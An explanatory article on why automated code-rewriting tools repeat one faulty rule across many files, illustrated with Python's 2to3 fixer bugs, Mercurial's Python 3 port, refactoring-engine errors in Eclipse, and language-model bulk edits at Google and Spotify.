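# Faults that an automatic code-rewriting tool copies into every file it changes

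## How a code-rewriting tool works and why its mistakes repeat

A code-rewriting tool is a program that changes source code automatically wherever its rules apply. Programmers use one when a simple change has to be made in many places, for example because a library has renamed a function or a new compiler will reject code that the old one accepted. Infrastructure teams at Google routinely change hundreds of thousands of references this way, and Hyrum Wright's *Large-Scale Changes*, an account of the practice there, puts the largest cases in the millions. The tools are worth using for much smaller changes too. Wright's rule of thumb is 500 edits, and LLVM's *Clang Transformer Tutorial*, a guide to a rewriting framework for C++, sets the threshold between 100 and 500 files.

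When a tool applies one rule in thousands of places, it repeats any mistake in that rule. The rule may be plainly wrong, or it may be right for ordinary code but wrong for an unusual case. If it is wrong only for the unusual case, the same mistake appears wherever that case occurs, often in code that still compiles and looks tidy.

### One renaming, step by step

Suppose that a Java project has a class `Connection` with a method `close`, and that its maintainers want to call the method `disconnect` instead. An unrelated class, `Window`, also has a method called `close`, which must keep its name. One file contains these lines:

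```java
void shutDown(Connection c, Window w) {
    c.close();   // close before the log rotates
    w.close();
}
```

The tool first parses the file into a syntax tree, a structured form of the program that it works on instead of raw text. In the tree, `c.close()` becomes a method call with two parts, the object `c` and the name `close`. An abstract syntax tree, the kind that compilers build, keeps the program's meaning but drops comments and spacing. The documentation of LibCST, a Python library for rewriting code, compares this loss to that of a JPEG image. Because programmers want to keep their comments, LibCST builds a fuller tree that retains them. Clang Transformer avoids the problem by matching patterns on the tree but editing the original text.

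Next the tool searches the tree for code that matches a rule. A rule consists of a pattern to look for, the conditions under which the rule applies, and the replacement code. *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (Allain, Blot and colleagues, 2026) compares three rule languages. In one of them, ast-grep, the pattern would be `$OBJ.close()`. Here `$OBJ` is a metavariable, which matches any expression in that position and lets the replacement code reuse it. The pattern matches both `c.close()` and `w.close()`.

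Only one of them should become a site, meaning a place in the code where a rule matches and makes an edit. Preconditions, the checks that must hold at a site before the tool may safely apply the rule there, decide which one. The obvious precondition in this case is that the object is a `Connection`. Others are easier to forget. `Connection` and its subclasses must not already have a different method called `disconnect`. The `close` method of `Connection` also must not come from Java's `AutoCloseable` interface, because Java itself calls `close` on such objects at the end of certain blocks, leaving no call in the source for the tool to find.

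If the checks succeed, the tool replaces `c.close()` with `c.disconnect()`, renames the method's declaration to match, and writes the file back to disk. It leaves the line `w.close()` unchanged.

This renaming is a refactoring, a restructuring of code that is meant to be behaviour-preserving, which means that the program does exactly what it did before. Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, sets a slightly weaker requirement, that the observable behaviour stays the same while the code becomes easier to understand and modify. One way to test whether an edit preserves behaviour is differential testing, which runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results. Some rewrites are not refactorings. A security fix should change what the program does for some inputs, so a comparison of the two versions has to allow for the intended difference.

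### Text, trees and types

Plain text replacement doesn't parse the code into a tree. Replacing "close" with "disconnect" throughout a file changes `w.close()` along with `c.close()`, alters the comment, and turns a variable called `closest` into `disconnectst`. Yahoo's web mail once made the same kind of mistake in English text. Computerworld's *Yahoo reevaluates its mail filters* reports that a filter meant to block malicious scripts replaced "eval" with "review" even in the middle of words, so "medieval" became "medireview". Yahoo confirmed that its software had been changing words, according to CBS News' *Yahoo! Can Make You Seem Like Yo-Yo*, and a corrected filter left "medieval" unchanged.

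A stricter text pattern, which accepts "close" only as a whole word, spares `closest` but still changes the comment and the window. The documentation of ast-grep calls text search of code "fast but imprecise", and a tree removes part of the imprecision, since a comment and a method call are different things in it. It does not remove all of it. The calls `c.close()` and `w.close()` have exactly the same shape, and what separates them is the type of the object, which a tool can learn only by doing some of a compiler's work. (Python's converter 2to3 had rules that worked on a tree without types.)

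Clang's tree does include types, but only within one translation unit, which is a source file together with the files it includes. LLVM's tutorial uses them in a case very close to the one above. The first version of its rule turns every call of a method named `size`, on any object, into a call of a free-standing function `Size`. The second version restricts the pattern to strings and leaves the rest of the rule unchanged. The type check is part of the pattern there, so the line between a pattern and a precondition depends partly on how a tool's designers chose to write rules. The difficulty does not depend on notation. *Large-Scale Automated Refactoring Using ClangMR* (Wright, Jasper and colleagues, 2013) observes that finding and transforming code in a semantically correct way gets harder as a codebase grows.

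### Where a fault can sit

A fault can sit in the pattern, in the preconditions, in the inserted code, or in a function that the inserted code calls.

A pattern that matches too much renames the window's method as well. How soon anyone notices depends on the language. Java's compiler rejects `w.disconnect()` because `Window` has no such method, but Python gives no error until the line runs. If the rule also renames declarations by name alone, `Window` gains a `disconnect` method, the whole project compiles, and only other people's programs that use `Window` break. A pattern can also match too little. One that covers calls written as `x.close()` misses Java's other notation, `Connection::close`, though the compiler reports that error. It also misses any call that a program assembles from a string while it runs, which the compiler cannot report.

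Preconditions have the longest history in research. Opdyke (1992), in *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks*, defined a set of refactorings that preserve behaviour if their preconditions are met. A few of them have a precondition that is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle it for every program. Toolmakers therefore approximate, and Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) note in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* that many check only some of the conditions a refactoring needs. *Diagnosing Refactoring Dangers* (2024) distinguishes preconditions that are too weak, which let wrong edits through, from those that are too strong, which block correct ones.

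The same renaming can reveal checks that are too weak in one tool and too strong in another. *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (2021) describes a tool that renames `getFullName` to `getName`, after which a test prints "John Smith" instead of "John". Another tool, JRRT, makes the same renaming and preserves the behaviour. The development environment Eclipse blocks the renaming, so its check is too strong, because a safe version of the edit exists. Blocked edits annoy programmers, and I expect this to push toolmakers towards weaker checks.

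 For a bulk change the weak condition is the dangerous one, since a refused edit leaves the old, working code in place.

Even when a rule picks the right place to change, the code it inserts can be wrong. LLVM's tutorial has a rule that removes an intermediate call, so that `my_object.child().foo()` becomes `my_object.foo()`. The rule's first version always writes a dot, but C++ needs an arrow when the object is a pointer, so `my_ptr->child().foo()` becomes `my_ptr.foo()`, which does not compile for an ordinary pointer. Other insertions compile but fail later. Gheyi and colleagues describe a case in IntelliJ IDEA, a Java editor, where the original code read the first element of an array only if a condition held. The editor moved the code into a new method and passed the element as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before it enters a method, so the program now read the element every time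 and crashed when the array was empty.

Lastly, every rewritten call may be correct while the function it calls has a bug. If `Size` returned a wrong length for some strings, each rewritten call would inherit the error, and nobody could find it by reading the edits. This kind of fault is also the easiest to repair, because one change to `Size` corrects all the callers, whereas the other kinds leave wrong text in every affected file.

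### One cause, many copies

A shared fault appears at many sites but has one cause, such as a wrong rule. A rule is deterministic, as Allain and colleagues stress, so it always makes the same edit to the same code in the same circumstances. One wrong site is therefore good evidence that all similar sites are wrong. When fifty people make five thousand edits by hand, one may mistype a name, another skip a file and a third misunderstand an odd case, so a reviewer who finds one mistake learns little about the others. Programs that contain a shared fault are open to correlated failure, which means they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities therefore underestimates how likely they are to fail together.

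Uniform edits also make mistakes harder to spot. Reviewers often notice a slip because one edit differs from its neighbours, but the edits from a wrong rule all look alike. Google also runs automatic formatters over generated edits so that they blend in with code that people wrote. This helps later readers, but it makes a faulty edit look as good as a correct one.

A script that runs on enough code is nearly certain to meet unusual cases. A system at Spotify applies transformations across thousands of software components, and the company's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* remarks that a script run on that scale hits "every corner case". One of Spotify's scripts only updates the listed dependencies of Java projects, but it grew to more than 20,000 lines as engineers dealt with the exceptions, according to the company's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025).

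Repeated mistakes are also easier to correct because they share a single cause. Wright reports that errors in Google's large changes generally fall into a small set of categories, so a central team can keep a playbook for them. Before the edits go into the codebase, the team can correct the rule and generate all the edits again. Afterwards, correction is harder because the old code that the rule matches is gone, so someone has to write a second rule that matches the first one's wrong output.

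### Reading the rule and a sample

At one minute per edit, ten thousand edits would take about 167 hours to read, and few people could stay attentive past the first hour. At Google, Wright writes, local code owners trusted the teams behind large changes too much and often reviewed the edits only cursorily. Google now sends most such changes to a "global approver", a single expert in the language or library who learns from the author what to expect. The approver uses pattern-based software to accept edits that look as expected and reads only the anomalies, which come from merge conflicts or tool malfunctions.

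Chromium's *Chrome Large Scale Changes* emphasizes reviewing the plan before the edits go out, partly because dozens or hundreds of engineers will see the edits without knowing anything about the change. For routine maintenance, Spotify has merged more than 2.5 million automated change requests, the vast majority without human involvement.

Checking the rule and a few outputs is a reasonable use of limited attention, but it assumes that the unread sites resemble the ones somebody read. If an unusual case occurs at one site in a thousand, a reviewer who reads fifty sites at random will probably miss it. Automatic approval misses less, but because it compares each edit with what the author and approver expect, it passes every edit that reflects their own misunderstanding.

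Tests are supposed to catch the remaining mistakes. Google runs every test that depends on a changed file, directly or through other files, and Wright finds large changes much easier in statically typed languages, where compiler-based tools can reject invalid edits before testing. But Gheyi and colleagues cite earlier research in which many developers' tests did not exercise many of the refactored methods and fields. When it submits these changes, Google also ignores tests that have recently been failing at random, because it considers the edit more trustworthy than the test. Wright concedes that a real regression could get through this way but says this happens very rarely.

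Reviewing the plan sometimes stops a rule entirely. Google's committee for large changes rejected a proposal to convert every `NULL` in its C++ code to the newer `nullptr` because it considered the change dangerous. C++ may treat `NULL` as a number, so replacing it can change which of several functions with the same name a call reaches, even though `NULL` and `nullptr` look interchangeable.

### Bulk edits without a rule

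Since about 2025, some companies have given part of this work to language models. In a language-model bulk edit, an engineer describes the change in ordinary words and a model writes the new code for each file. Spotify replaced its migration scripts with an agent that takes a prompt, but kept the software that selects projects, opens change requests and merges them. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes a system in which software marks each line likely to need a change with an instruction in natural language, and the model predicts the edits, including related ones elsewhere in the files. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025) reports 93,574 edits in 595 code changes over twelve months, with three developers in charge. The model made about 69% of the edits.

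When a model makes edits from a prompt, it follows no explicit rule. The prompt states an aim, but nobody can tell from it exactly how the model will change a given piece of code, and Spotify warns that the output "can be unpredictable". Allain and colleagues used the least random setting for their models and still could not guarantee identical output from one run to the next. Checking fifty of these edits therefore gives a reviewer less reason to trust the fifty-first than checking fifty edits made by a rule would. Correcting mistakes is also messier, because rewording the prompt may fix the faulty edits but also change correct ones.

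Allain and colleagues study a way to keep the rule but have a model write it. The model works from an example of code before and after a change, and an ordinary rewriting tool then applies the rule. GPT-5.4, the strongest of their three models, wrote usable rules across most of their datasets, while the two smaller models handled simple local changes but struggled with complex migrations. An engineer can read and correct the rule before it runs. If the engineer misses a mistake, the tool will copy it just as it would copy a mistake in a rule written by a person.

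## Python's 2to3: rules that cannot see types

When Python 3.0 came out in December 2008, most existing Python programs could not run on it. The new version changed the syntax of `print`, moved parts of the standard library and gave ordinary strings a different type. Python's developers supplied a tool called 2to3 that rewrote Python 2 code as Python 3 code. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, was among the experts who wrote its rules. The project's public issue tracker still holds years of reports of those rules going wrong.

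Most of these faults occur because 2to3 worked from a file's syntax tree and never ran the program. Python 2 variables have no declared types, so the text `d.keys()` does not show whether `d` is a dictionary. The rules therefore had to be based on guesses, made in advance, about what such expressions meant.

### What a fixer did

The developers called 2to3's rules fixers, and each fixer handled one difference between the two versions. Python's *2to3*, the official manual, describes them one by one. Three of them apply to this short program:

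```python
city = raw_input("City: ")
if city <> "":
    print "Searching for", city
```

After conversion it looks like this:

```python
city = input("City: ")
if city != "":
    print("Searching for", city)
```

Many of 2to3's fixers needed no type information. One added the parentheses after `print`, another renamed `raw_input`, a third replaced the old inequality operator `<>`, and a fourth turned `except X, T` into `except X as T`.

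Users could switch each fixer on or off. A few were off by default, such as `idioms`, which turned `type(x) == SomeClass` into `isinstance(x, SomeClass)`. This edit can change what a program does, because `isinstance` also accepts subclasses of `SomeClass`. By default, 2to3 only printed the proposed changes. With the `-w` option, it wrote them to disk and kept a backup of the original file. When it found code that needed a change it could not make, it printed a warning below the changes for that file.

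A fixer consisted of a pattern and a function that built the replacement. The function could inspect the surrounding syntax tree and decline to make an edit, so fixers could have preconditions. But a precondition could only test what was in the tree or, at most, on the disk.

### StringType and StringTypes

Python 2 had two kinds of string. The type `str` held bytes and `unicode` held text. In Python 3, `str` holds text and a separate type, `bytes`, holds bytes. Python 2's `types` module also had its own names for these types, and 2to3 converted them as follows:

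| Python 2 name | What it stood for | 2to3's output |
|---|---|---|
| `types.StringType` | byte strings | `bytes` |
| `types.UnicodeType` | text strings | `str` |
| `types.StringTypes` | a tuple of both types | `str` |

The last line replaces a tuple with a single type. In March 2009, three months after Python 3.0 appeared, Fürstenau (2009), in *2to3 wrong for types.StringTypes*, reported it as an error and proposed `(str, bytes)` instead. Programmers often used the tuple in membership tests, and the conversion broke these:

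```python
if type(x) in types.StringTypes:    # Python 2
if type(x) in str:                  # after 2to3
```

The second line raises an error whenever it runs, because Python cannot search inside a type. Löwis (2009) replied on the tracker that the old rule did handle the other common use, converting `isinstance(x, types.StringTypes)` to the valid `isinstance(x, str)`, though he agreed that a tuple would be correct in more cases. Peterson (2009), who maintained the tool, thought the problem was that nobody could tell whether a programmer had meant `StringTypes` to cover text only or both text and bytes. He considered removing the conversion and printing a warning.

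Peterson rejected the patch. He thought the old and new outputs were about equally wrong, and the old one was "released behavior" that people might depend on. The second reason makes more sense for packages that ran 2to3 at every installation, a practice described below, than for a project that runs the tool once.

Three years later Hammond (2012), in *2to3 fails to convert types.StringTypes appropriately*, opened issue 13938 for the same crash and attached a patch. Collins (2015), in *2to3 converts StringTypes to a tuple*, applied the patch in July 2015. It changed one line of the fixer, which then output `(str,)`, a tuple with one member, so the membership test ran without an error.

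The patch did not always produce correct code. As Hammond noted when he submitted it, the expression `types.StringType in types.StringTypes` is true in Python 2, but its converted form, `bytes in (str,)`, is false. A check that accepted byte strings before conversion therefore rejects them afterwards. Before the patch, the converted program stopped with an error on the faulty line, but with the patch it continued down the wrong branch, which is harder to notice.

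A similar loss occurred when two fixers each made a reasonable change. Python 2's `basestring` covered both kinds of string, and 2to3 converted both `basestring` and `unicode` to `str`. In 2019 a programmer converting a large codebase, who posted on the tracker as bkline (2019), showed what this did to tests of the following form, which the codebase used "in many, many places":

```python
# Python 2
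if isinstance(title, basestring):
    if not isinstance(title, unicode):
        title = title.decode("utf-8")

# after 2to3
if isinstance(title, str):
    if not isinstance(title, str):
        title = title.decode("utf-8")
```

The inner condition can never be true now, so the line that decodes bytes never runs. Byte strings fail the outer test and go to the code that handled non-string values. The programmer had followed the advice of Python's own documentation in writing the original test, so the pattern was probably common elsewhere.

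### has_key and the "in" operator

Python 2 dictionaries had a method `has_key`, which Python 3 dropped in favour of the operator `in`. The fixer turned `d.has_key(k)` into `k in d`, which is equivalent for dictionaries. Google's *Fixer for has_key()* (2006), the source code of the rule, adds parentheses where the new operator would otherwise combine wrongly with its neighbours. For example, it turns `d.has_key(k) == flag` into `(k in d) == flag`, because without the parentheses Python would read the line as two chained comparisons, `k in d` and `d == flag`.

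The fault that users found in compound expressions was about spacing. Rippey (2016), in *2to3*, filed issue 27855 with this example:

```python
a.has_key(b)and x    # Python 2
b in aand x          # after 2to3
```

Python 2 accepts the first line because the closing parenthesis separates the call from `and`. 2to3's tree stored any blank space with the word that followed it, and here no space preceded `and`. When the fixer moved `a` to the end of its expression, it produced `aand`, and the line was no longer valid Python.

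Rippey filed the issue against Python 3.4. Vander Weele (2016) replied that he could not reproduce it in versions 2.7.12, 3.4.5 or 3.5.2, but his test file had a space before `and`, so his result does not rule out the fault in those versions. Two days after the report, the issue's title included the words "without trailing space", and Reedy (2016) had changed the listed versions to 3.5 and 3.6. He suspected that other fixers might have the same fault but had not checked. Loading the converted file would have revealed this mistake at once.

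Classes that define `has_key` themselves are a more serious matter. A comment at the top of the fixer warns that it changes every call of a method with that name, regardless of the object's class. Suppose that a program contains this class:

```python
class Registry(object):
    def __init__(self):
        self.members = {}
    def has_key(self, name):
        return name.lower() in self.members
```

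2to3 leaves the `has_key` method in `Registry` alone but converts the calls to it, so `registry.has_key("Alice")` becomes `"Alice" in registry`. Python then looks for a `__contains__` method, which `Registry` lacks. Next it tries to go through the object's contents one by one, but `Registry` has no method for that either, so the program stops with an error.

If the class did have such a method, the outcome could be worse, because the converted call could give a wrong answer without crashing. Iterating over the registry might yield the stored names, all in lower case. Python would compare each with "Alice", find no match and return false, where `has_key` returned true. Adding the line `__contains__ = has_key` to the class corrects every converted call.

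The pattern was also too narrow. It matched only direct calls, so it missed code that stored the method in a variable, as in `m = d.has_key`, and called it later. On Python 3, that assignment fails for an ordinary dictionary. The same comment lists this case.

### Wrapping keys() and items() in list()

In Python 2, `d.keys()` returned a new list. In Python 3 it returns a view, an object that shows the dictionary's current keys without copying them. Code that sorts the result in place or gets its first element by index works on a list but not on a view. 2to3 therefore converted `d.keys()` to `list(d.keys())`, and did the same for `items()` and `values()`.

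For a dictionary this gives the program the same kind of separate copy that it had before. Often the copy is unnecessary, and in July 2007 a colleague asked van Rossum whether the tool could add `list()` only where the code needed it. van Rossum (2007) answered that the tool could not know. Even a plain loop, which seems an obvious exception, is not always safe:

```python
for name in sessions.keys():
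    if sessions[name].expired():
        del sessions[name]
```

In Python 2 this loop iterates over a copy, so deleting entries is safe. In Python 3 it iterates over the dictionary itself and stops with an error once an entry is deleted.

Van Rossum had already tried a second dictionary fixer, which he added in February 2007 (*r53728*) and called "less safe but more practical". It left `d.keys()` as it was and only renamed `d.iterkeys()`, a Python 2 method that went through the keys without making a list. The output was prettier but had more bugs. A month later, Andrew McNamara argued that the cautious fixer's ugly output was useful because it stood out. In *Python-3000 upgrade path*, van Rossum (2007) agreed and withdrew the second fixer, writing that it had "done enough damage".

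The cautious fixer left out `list()` in a few places where another function used up the result immediately, such as `sorted(d.keys())`. These exceptions wrongly included `enumerate`, which numbers the items of a sequence but fetches them one at a time, so a loop over `enumerate(d.keys())` can delete entries from `d` before all the keys have been fetched. A change logged by Python (2007) removed `enumerate` from the exceptions that September.

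Other people later made the same mistake with loops. The developers of a converter that reused 2to3's fixer saw no reason for `list()` in a `for` loop and took it out, and a later change on GitHub, *Add back list() when iterating over d.items() in a for statement*, restored it. When the developers of the storage system Tahoe-LAFS moved to Python 3, they left many loops unchanged because they saw no `del` in them, and then worried that they had missed some. Their script, *audit dict for loops*, runs the cautious fixer over the finished code so that a person can check the changes for loops that need the copy.

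The extra copies clutter the code and take time and memory, which matters for a dictionary with millions of entries. The Porting Guide, a handbook for moving to Python 3, said the fixer's changes were "very often" not ideal and advised treating them as markers of places to edit by hand. Few programmers would have wanted to edit thousands of loops by hand, and leaving the copies in place was usually safe.

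The rewrite was less safe for objects other than dictionaries. Devarakonda (2018), in *check type of object in fix_dict.py in 2to3*, observed that the fixer changed calls to methods such as `values()` on every kind of object. If a class for database queries had a `values()` method that returned another query, the fixer would change `query.values().newest()` to `list(query.values()).newest()`, and the program would fail because lists have no `newest` method.

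Devarakonda proposed checking the type at run time, with converted code such as `list(d.keys()) if type(d) == dict else d.keys()`. This could have worked for plain dictionaries, but `type(d) == dict` is false for subclasses of `dict`, so their keys would not have been copied into a list. The first version of the patch also produced invalid code inside longer conditional expressions, as Devarakonda conceded, because it omitted a pair of parentheses.

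### Guessing from neighbouring files

In Python 2, `import spam` inside a package (a folder of Python modules) could load either a module from the same folder or one from elsewhere on the system. Python 3 requires `from . import spam` for the local module. Since the old line looks the same in both cases, 2to3's import fixer checked which files were in the same folder as the one it was converting.

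An early version of Python's *Fixer for import statements* checks for local imports in a function named `probably_a_local_import`. The function first looks for `__init__.py`, the file that marks a folder as a package. It then looks for a file with the module's name and a suitable ending, such as `.py`. Its list of endings includes `pathsep`, the character that separates folder names in a search path (a colon on Unix). The author probably meant the slash, which would have matched subfolders.

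Later versions did match subfolders, including ones that had nothing to do with Python. Regebro (2013), in *stdlib import mistaken for local by import_fixer*, reported that a plain folder with the same name as a standard module was enough to make the fixer treat the import as local. With a folder called `datetime` next to the file, `import datetime` became `from . import datetime`, and Python then looked for the date functions in the wrong place. Regebro contrasted this with an earlier report of the opposite error, in which 2to3 treated a local import as global because the module was written in C and had not been built yet.

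The outcome could also depend on the operating system. Windows ignores case in file names, but Python module names are case-sensitive. Canepa (2014), in *fix_import in 2to3 adds spurious relative import (windows)*, traced some incorrect local imports to this difference. The same file could therefore convert correctly on a developer's computer but incorrectly on a user's.

Fixers also interfered with one another. Python 3 moved `StringIO` from the module `cStringIO` to `io`, and one fixer made that change correctly. But if the package had its own module called `io`, the import fixer then treated the name that the first fixer had just written as a reference to the local module. Each fixer did what its author intended, but Kern (2010) showed that the result was `from .io import StringIO`.

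A mixed line could stop the fixer altogether. Fackler (2013), in *lib2to3.fixes.fix_import gets confused*, reported one that he had found while working on the version control program Mercurial:

```python
import error, osutil, encoding, collections
```

Three of these modules belong to Mercurial and the fourth to Python. The fixer changed none of them. Another developer later pointed out that 2to3 did print a warning, "absolute and local imports together", so anyone who read the log could have split the line by hand.

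### Division, text and bytes

2to3 could not make some changes correctly from syntax alone. Division is the simplest example. In Python 2, `7 / 2` gives 3, because dividing two whole numbers discards the remainder. In Python 3 it gives 3.5. The operator `//` discards the remainder in both versions, but replacing every `/` with `//` would break divisions of decimal numbers, since `7.0 // 2` gives 3.0 instead of 3.5. The right operator for `total / count` depends on whether both values are whole numbers, which the syntax tree does not show.

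2to3 did not change division. If a program uses the result to pick an item from a list, Python 3 stops with an error because it does not accept a decimal number as a position. If the result is a price or a page count, the program prints a different number without an error. Python 2's `-3` option warned about such divisions, but only on lines that the test run reached. A later converter, futurize, could insert calls to a helper function that checks both numbers while the program runs and divides as Python 2 did. This preserves the behaviour but leaves the code full of helper calls.

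Strings raised the same problem on a larger scale. A plain `'GIF'` is a byte string in Python 2 and text in Python 3. Suppose that a program reads the first three bytes of an image file and compares them with `'GIF'`:

```python
if data[:3] == 'GIF':
    show_animation(data)
```

A line that compares bytes with `'GIF'` is valid in both Python 2 and Python 3, and 2to3 does not change it. In Python 3 the comparison is always false, because bytes never equal text. The programmer should have written `b'GIF'`, but adding the `b` to every string would damage the ones that really are text.

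A clean run of 2to3 therefore showed only that the tool could read the files and that no fixer had found a case that its author had marked for a warning. It did not show that the output was valid Python. Besides the `aand` example, *Bug in 2to3 concerning import statements* (Cannon, 2016) discussed a converted line, `from . import py2exe.mf as modulefinder`, that Python cannot parse. corona10 (2019) described another case in which the fixer for `filter` left out necessary parentheses.

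Loading every converted file in Python 3 catches errors like these, but it does not catch a wrong name that fails only when the line containing it runs. Kumaran (2009), in *2to3 wont convert Cookie.Cookie properly*, found that 2to3 turned `Cookie.Cookie` into `http.cookies.Cookie`, a class that does not exist. A program with that mistake in a rarely used function would start normally.

### Conversion at installation

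Some projects never looked at the converted code at all. Most Python packages used a library called setuptools to build and install themselves, and setuptools offered this option:

```python
setup(name="example", version="1.0", use_2to3=True)
```

The maintainers kept writing Python 2. When somebody installed the package on Python 3, setuptools copied the source files, ran 2to3 on the copies and installed the result. The converted code existed only on users' computers. Any warnings went into an installation log. Users had little reason to read it, and most didn't know enough to act on the warnings.

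Converting code automatically at installation meant maintainers did not have to keep a second copy of it. This was attractive in the early years because writing one program for both versions was so hard. Python 3.0 had even removed `u''`, which marks a string as text in Python 2, and Szorc (2020) recalls in *Mercurial's Journey to and Reflections on Python 3* that early official advice was to rewrite the source for Python 3.

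It also meant that the maintainers did not control which version of the rules their users ran, because the fixers came with each user's copy of Python. Collins corrected the `StringTypes` rule in 2015 in the branches for Python 3.6 and 2.7. The same release of a package could then contain `(str,)` when installed on Python 3.6 and the faulty `str` when installed on an older Python 3. The advantage was that the project's own files contained no converted code, so every later installation that used a corrected fixer got the correction, and nobody had to find the old mistakes.

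Python 3.3 brought back `u''` in September 2012, and in the following years more projects moved to a single codebase that ran on both Python 2 and 3. Setuptools deprecated `use_2to3` in 2020 and removed it in version 58, in September 2021. Packages that still set the option then failed to install, with a message that `use_2to3` was invalid. Users could avoid the error by installing an older setuptools, but abandoned packages had no maintainer to convert them properly.

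### Mercurial's port

Fackler was trying to convert Mercurial, a large Python program that stores the history of other projects' files. Most of Mercurial's strings are bytes by design, since it must not alter the contents or names of those files. 2to3 left plain strings to become text, which was the wrong default for Mercurial.

According to Szorc, one of Mercurial's maintainers, the project instead rewrote its source each time Python 3 loaded it. A component that Szorc added in July 2016 put a `b` before every string without a prefix and adjusted a few common function calls. The files on disk did not change, so the project avoided editing tens of thousands of lines. The code had to keep running on Python 2, and the project's leader did not want every developer to think about Python 3 while most of the work was still on the old version. Adding the prefixes to the files would also have lengthened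 many lines and obscured who had written them.

The rule was right for most strings and wrong for a substantial minority. Many functions in Python 3's standard library accept only text, so the developers had to build a growing layer of functions that converted between the two types. One side effect surprised them. Python lets a program pass named options to a function from a dictionary:

```python
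opts = {'rev': 'tip'}
update(**opts)
```

After the rewrite, the dictionary's key was `b'rev'`, and Python 3 rejects bytes as the name of an option. The developers wrote functions to convert such keys to text before a call and back to bytes after it. To keep individual strings as text, they added the prefix `r`, which made the rewriter skip them. Calls to `keys()` and `items()` also needed attention. In a *py3* patch, Goyal (2017) added `list()` by hand around a call to `items()` so that the program could take the first element.

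Mercurial's developers found these failures by running the program. They first tracked which commands worked at all, and by December 2016 they had `hg version`, which prints the version number, working. During 2017 they began to record which tests passed on Python 3. That November Szorc made the test system report exceptions, and he later had it list the most frequent ones first. The ordering helped because the exception at the top of the list often came from a problem that affected many tests. Fixing that problem could also uncover failures it had hidden.

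The rewriter stayed in use until October 2019, when the developers removed it and wrote the `b` prefixes into the files. Mercurial 5.2, the first release to support Python 3, followed on 5 November, nearly eleven years after Python 3.0. The tests passed, but Szorc expected users to keep finding "a long tail of random bugs" for years, because the tests did not cover all the code and Python checks little before a program runs.

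He has gone back and forth on whether converting every string was right. Examining each one first would have avoided many of the side effects, but on balance he defends the decision because it let a few people make progress while everyone else worked on the product. It probably helped that the people who chose the rule also ran the tests and knew that most of Mercurial's strings were bytes, whereas 2to3's developers had to write rules for programs they had never seen.

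### The case for 2to3, and its removal

A bug tracker collects failures, so the reports above cannot show how often 2to3 was right. They neither confirm nor refute the official manual's claim that the fixers "will handle almost all code". But much of a conversion is mechanical, and doing that part by hand would have introduced other kinds of mistakes.

Where the developers saw a choice between ugly code and unsafe code, they usually chose the ugly code, as with `list()`. The programmer who wrote sixer, a competing converter, defended 2to3 on Python's tracker in 2019. He called its heuristics practical and its unnecessary edits a trade-off, although he did not greatly admire the tool. The manual also documents some limits. For example, the fixer for `raise`, the statement that signals an error, gives an incorrect translation if the exception is a tuple.

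This defence covers the unnecessary copies better than it covers the string types. `list(d.keys())` is wasteful when the guess is wrong, but a dictionary still behaves as before. Wrongly converting both `basestring` and `unicode` to `str` can change what the program does. For that test, 2to3 could have printed a warning and left the decision to a programmer, as Peterson had considered doing for `StringTypes`. A large project might then have faced thousands of warnings, and people tend to stop reading warnings long before they have seen that many.

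Many reported faults were never fixed. In October 2021, Katriel closed Regebro's issue as "wont fix", along with other open issues about 2to3 (Katriel, 2021, *stdlib import mistaken for local by import_fixer*). By then Python 2 had been out of official support for almost two years, and few projects still needed the conversion.

The tool also could no longer read current Python. According to Python's manual, Python 3.9 switched to a more flexible parser, while 2to3's library, lib2to3, kept an older kind that could not parse syntax added in Python 3.10. The developers announced the coming deprecation in version 3.9, made it official in 3.11, and removed both the tool and the library in 3.13, released in October 2024. The manual recommends either LibCST or parso, two other libraries, for rewriting Python code.

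## Refactoring tools and automatic fixers that change behaviour

2to3 had to rely on guesses because Python 2 code does not declare its types. Java code does, and Java editors such as Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA track every class and method in a project. Their refactoring engines, which restructure code at a programmer's request, have far more information about the code than 2to3 had. They still sometimes produce programs that compile but behave differently from the originals.

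An engine relies on preconditions to prevent this. It checks whether the request makes sense, prompts for missing details such as a new name, and checks the planned edits for conflicts before writing them. For example, Eclipse can make a Java method static, so that it belongs to a class rather than to any one object. *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Engine Bugs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the checks for this edit. The method must not be a constructor, and no subclass may override it (replace it with its own version), because subclasses cannot override static methods. If a check fails, the engine warns the programmer. If every check passes, the engine edits the code, even in cases that the checks do not cover.

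### Pulling a method up

The refactoring Pull Up Method moves a method from a class to its parent, usually so that other subclasses can share it. Soares and Gheyi, in *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines*, a summary of Soares's doctoral thesis, give an example in which Eclipse 4.3 gets this wrong:

```java
class A {
    int k() { return 1; }
}
class B extends A {
    int k() { return 2; }
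    int m() { return super.k(); }
    public int test() { return m(); }
}
```

Both classes have a method `k`. In `B`, the expression `super.k()` calls the parent's version, so `test` returns 1. Now a programmer asks Eclipse to pull `m` up into `A`:

```java
class A {
    int k() { return 1; }
    int m() { return this.k(); }
}
class B extends A {
    int k() { return 2; }
    public int test() { return m(); }
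}
```

Eclipse could not keep `super.k()`, because inside `A`, `super` refers to `A`'s parent class, which has no `k`. It wrote `this.k()` instead, and the program compiles. But `this` is still an object of class `B`, and Java chooses a method by the object's actual class, so the call runs the `k` in `B`, and `test` returns 2 without any error or warning.

The safe response would have been to refuse the refactoring, because code in `A` has no ordinary way to call its own `k` on an object whose class overrides it. Eclipse had more than 3,000 unit tests for its refactorings at the time, but they missed this case. An early version of JRRT, a research tool built with formal methods to make refactoring more reliable, made the same mistake.

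A refactoring tool can also change behaviour by leaving a call unchanged. Gheyi and colleagues describe Eclipse pushing a method down from a class to its subclass without changing the method's call to `super.k()`. In the subclass, `super` refers to a different class, so the program prints 20 instead of 10.

### Testing the engines on generated programs

Developers who write tests by hand mostly test the preconditions they already know about. *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines*, a longer article by Soares, Gheyi and Massoni with the same title as the thesis summary, describes using a program called JDolly to generate the test inputs. JDolly starts from a formal description of a small part of Java and generates every program up to a set size that meets the tester's conditions. For Pull Up Method, one condition was that a subclass must have a method to move. Most of the programs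 had fewer than 15 lines, and every method body was a single `return` statement.

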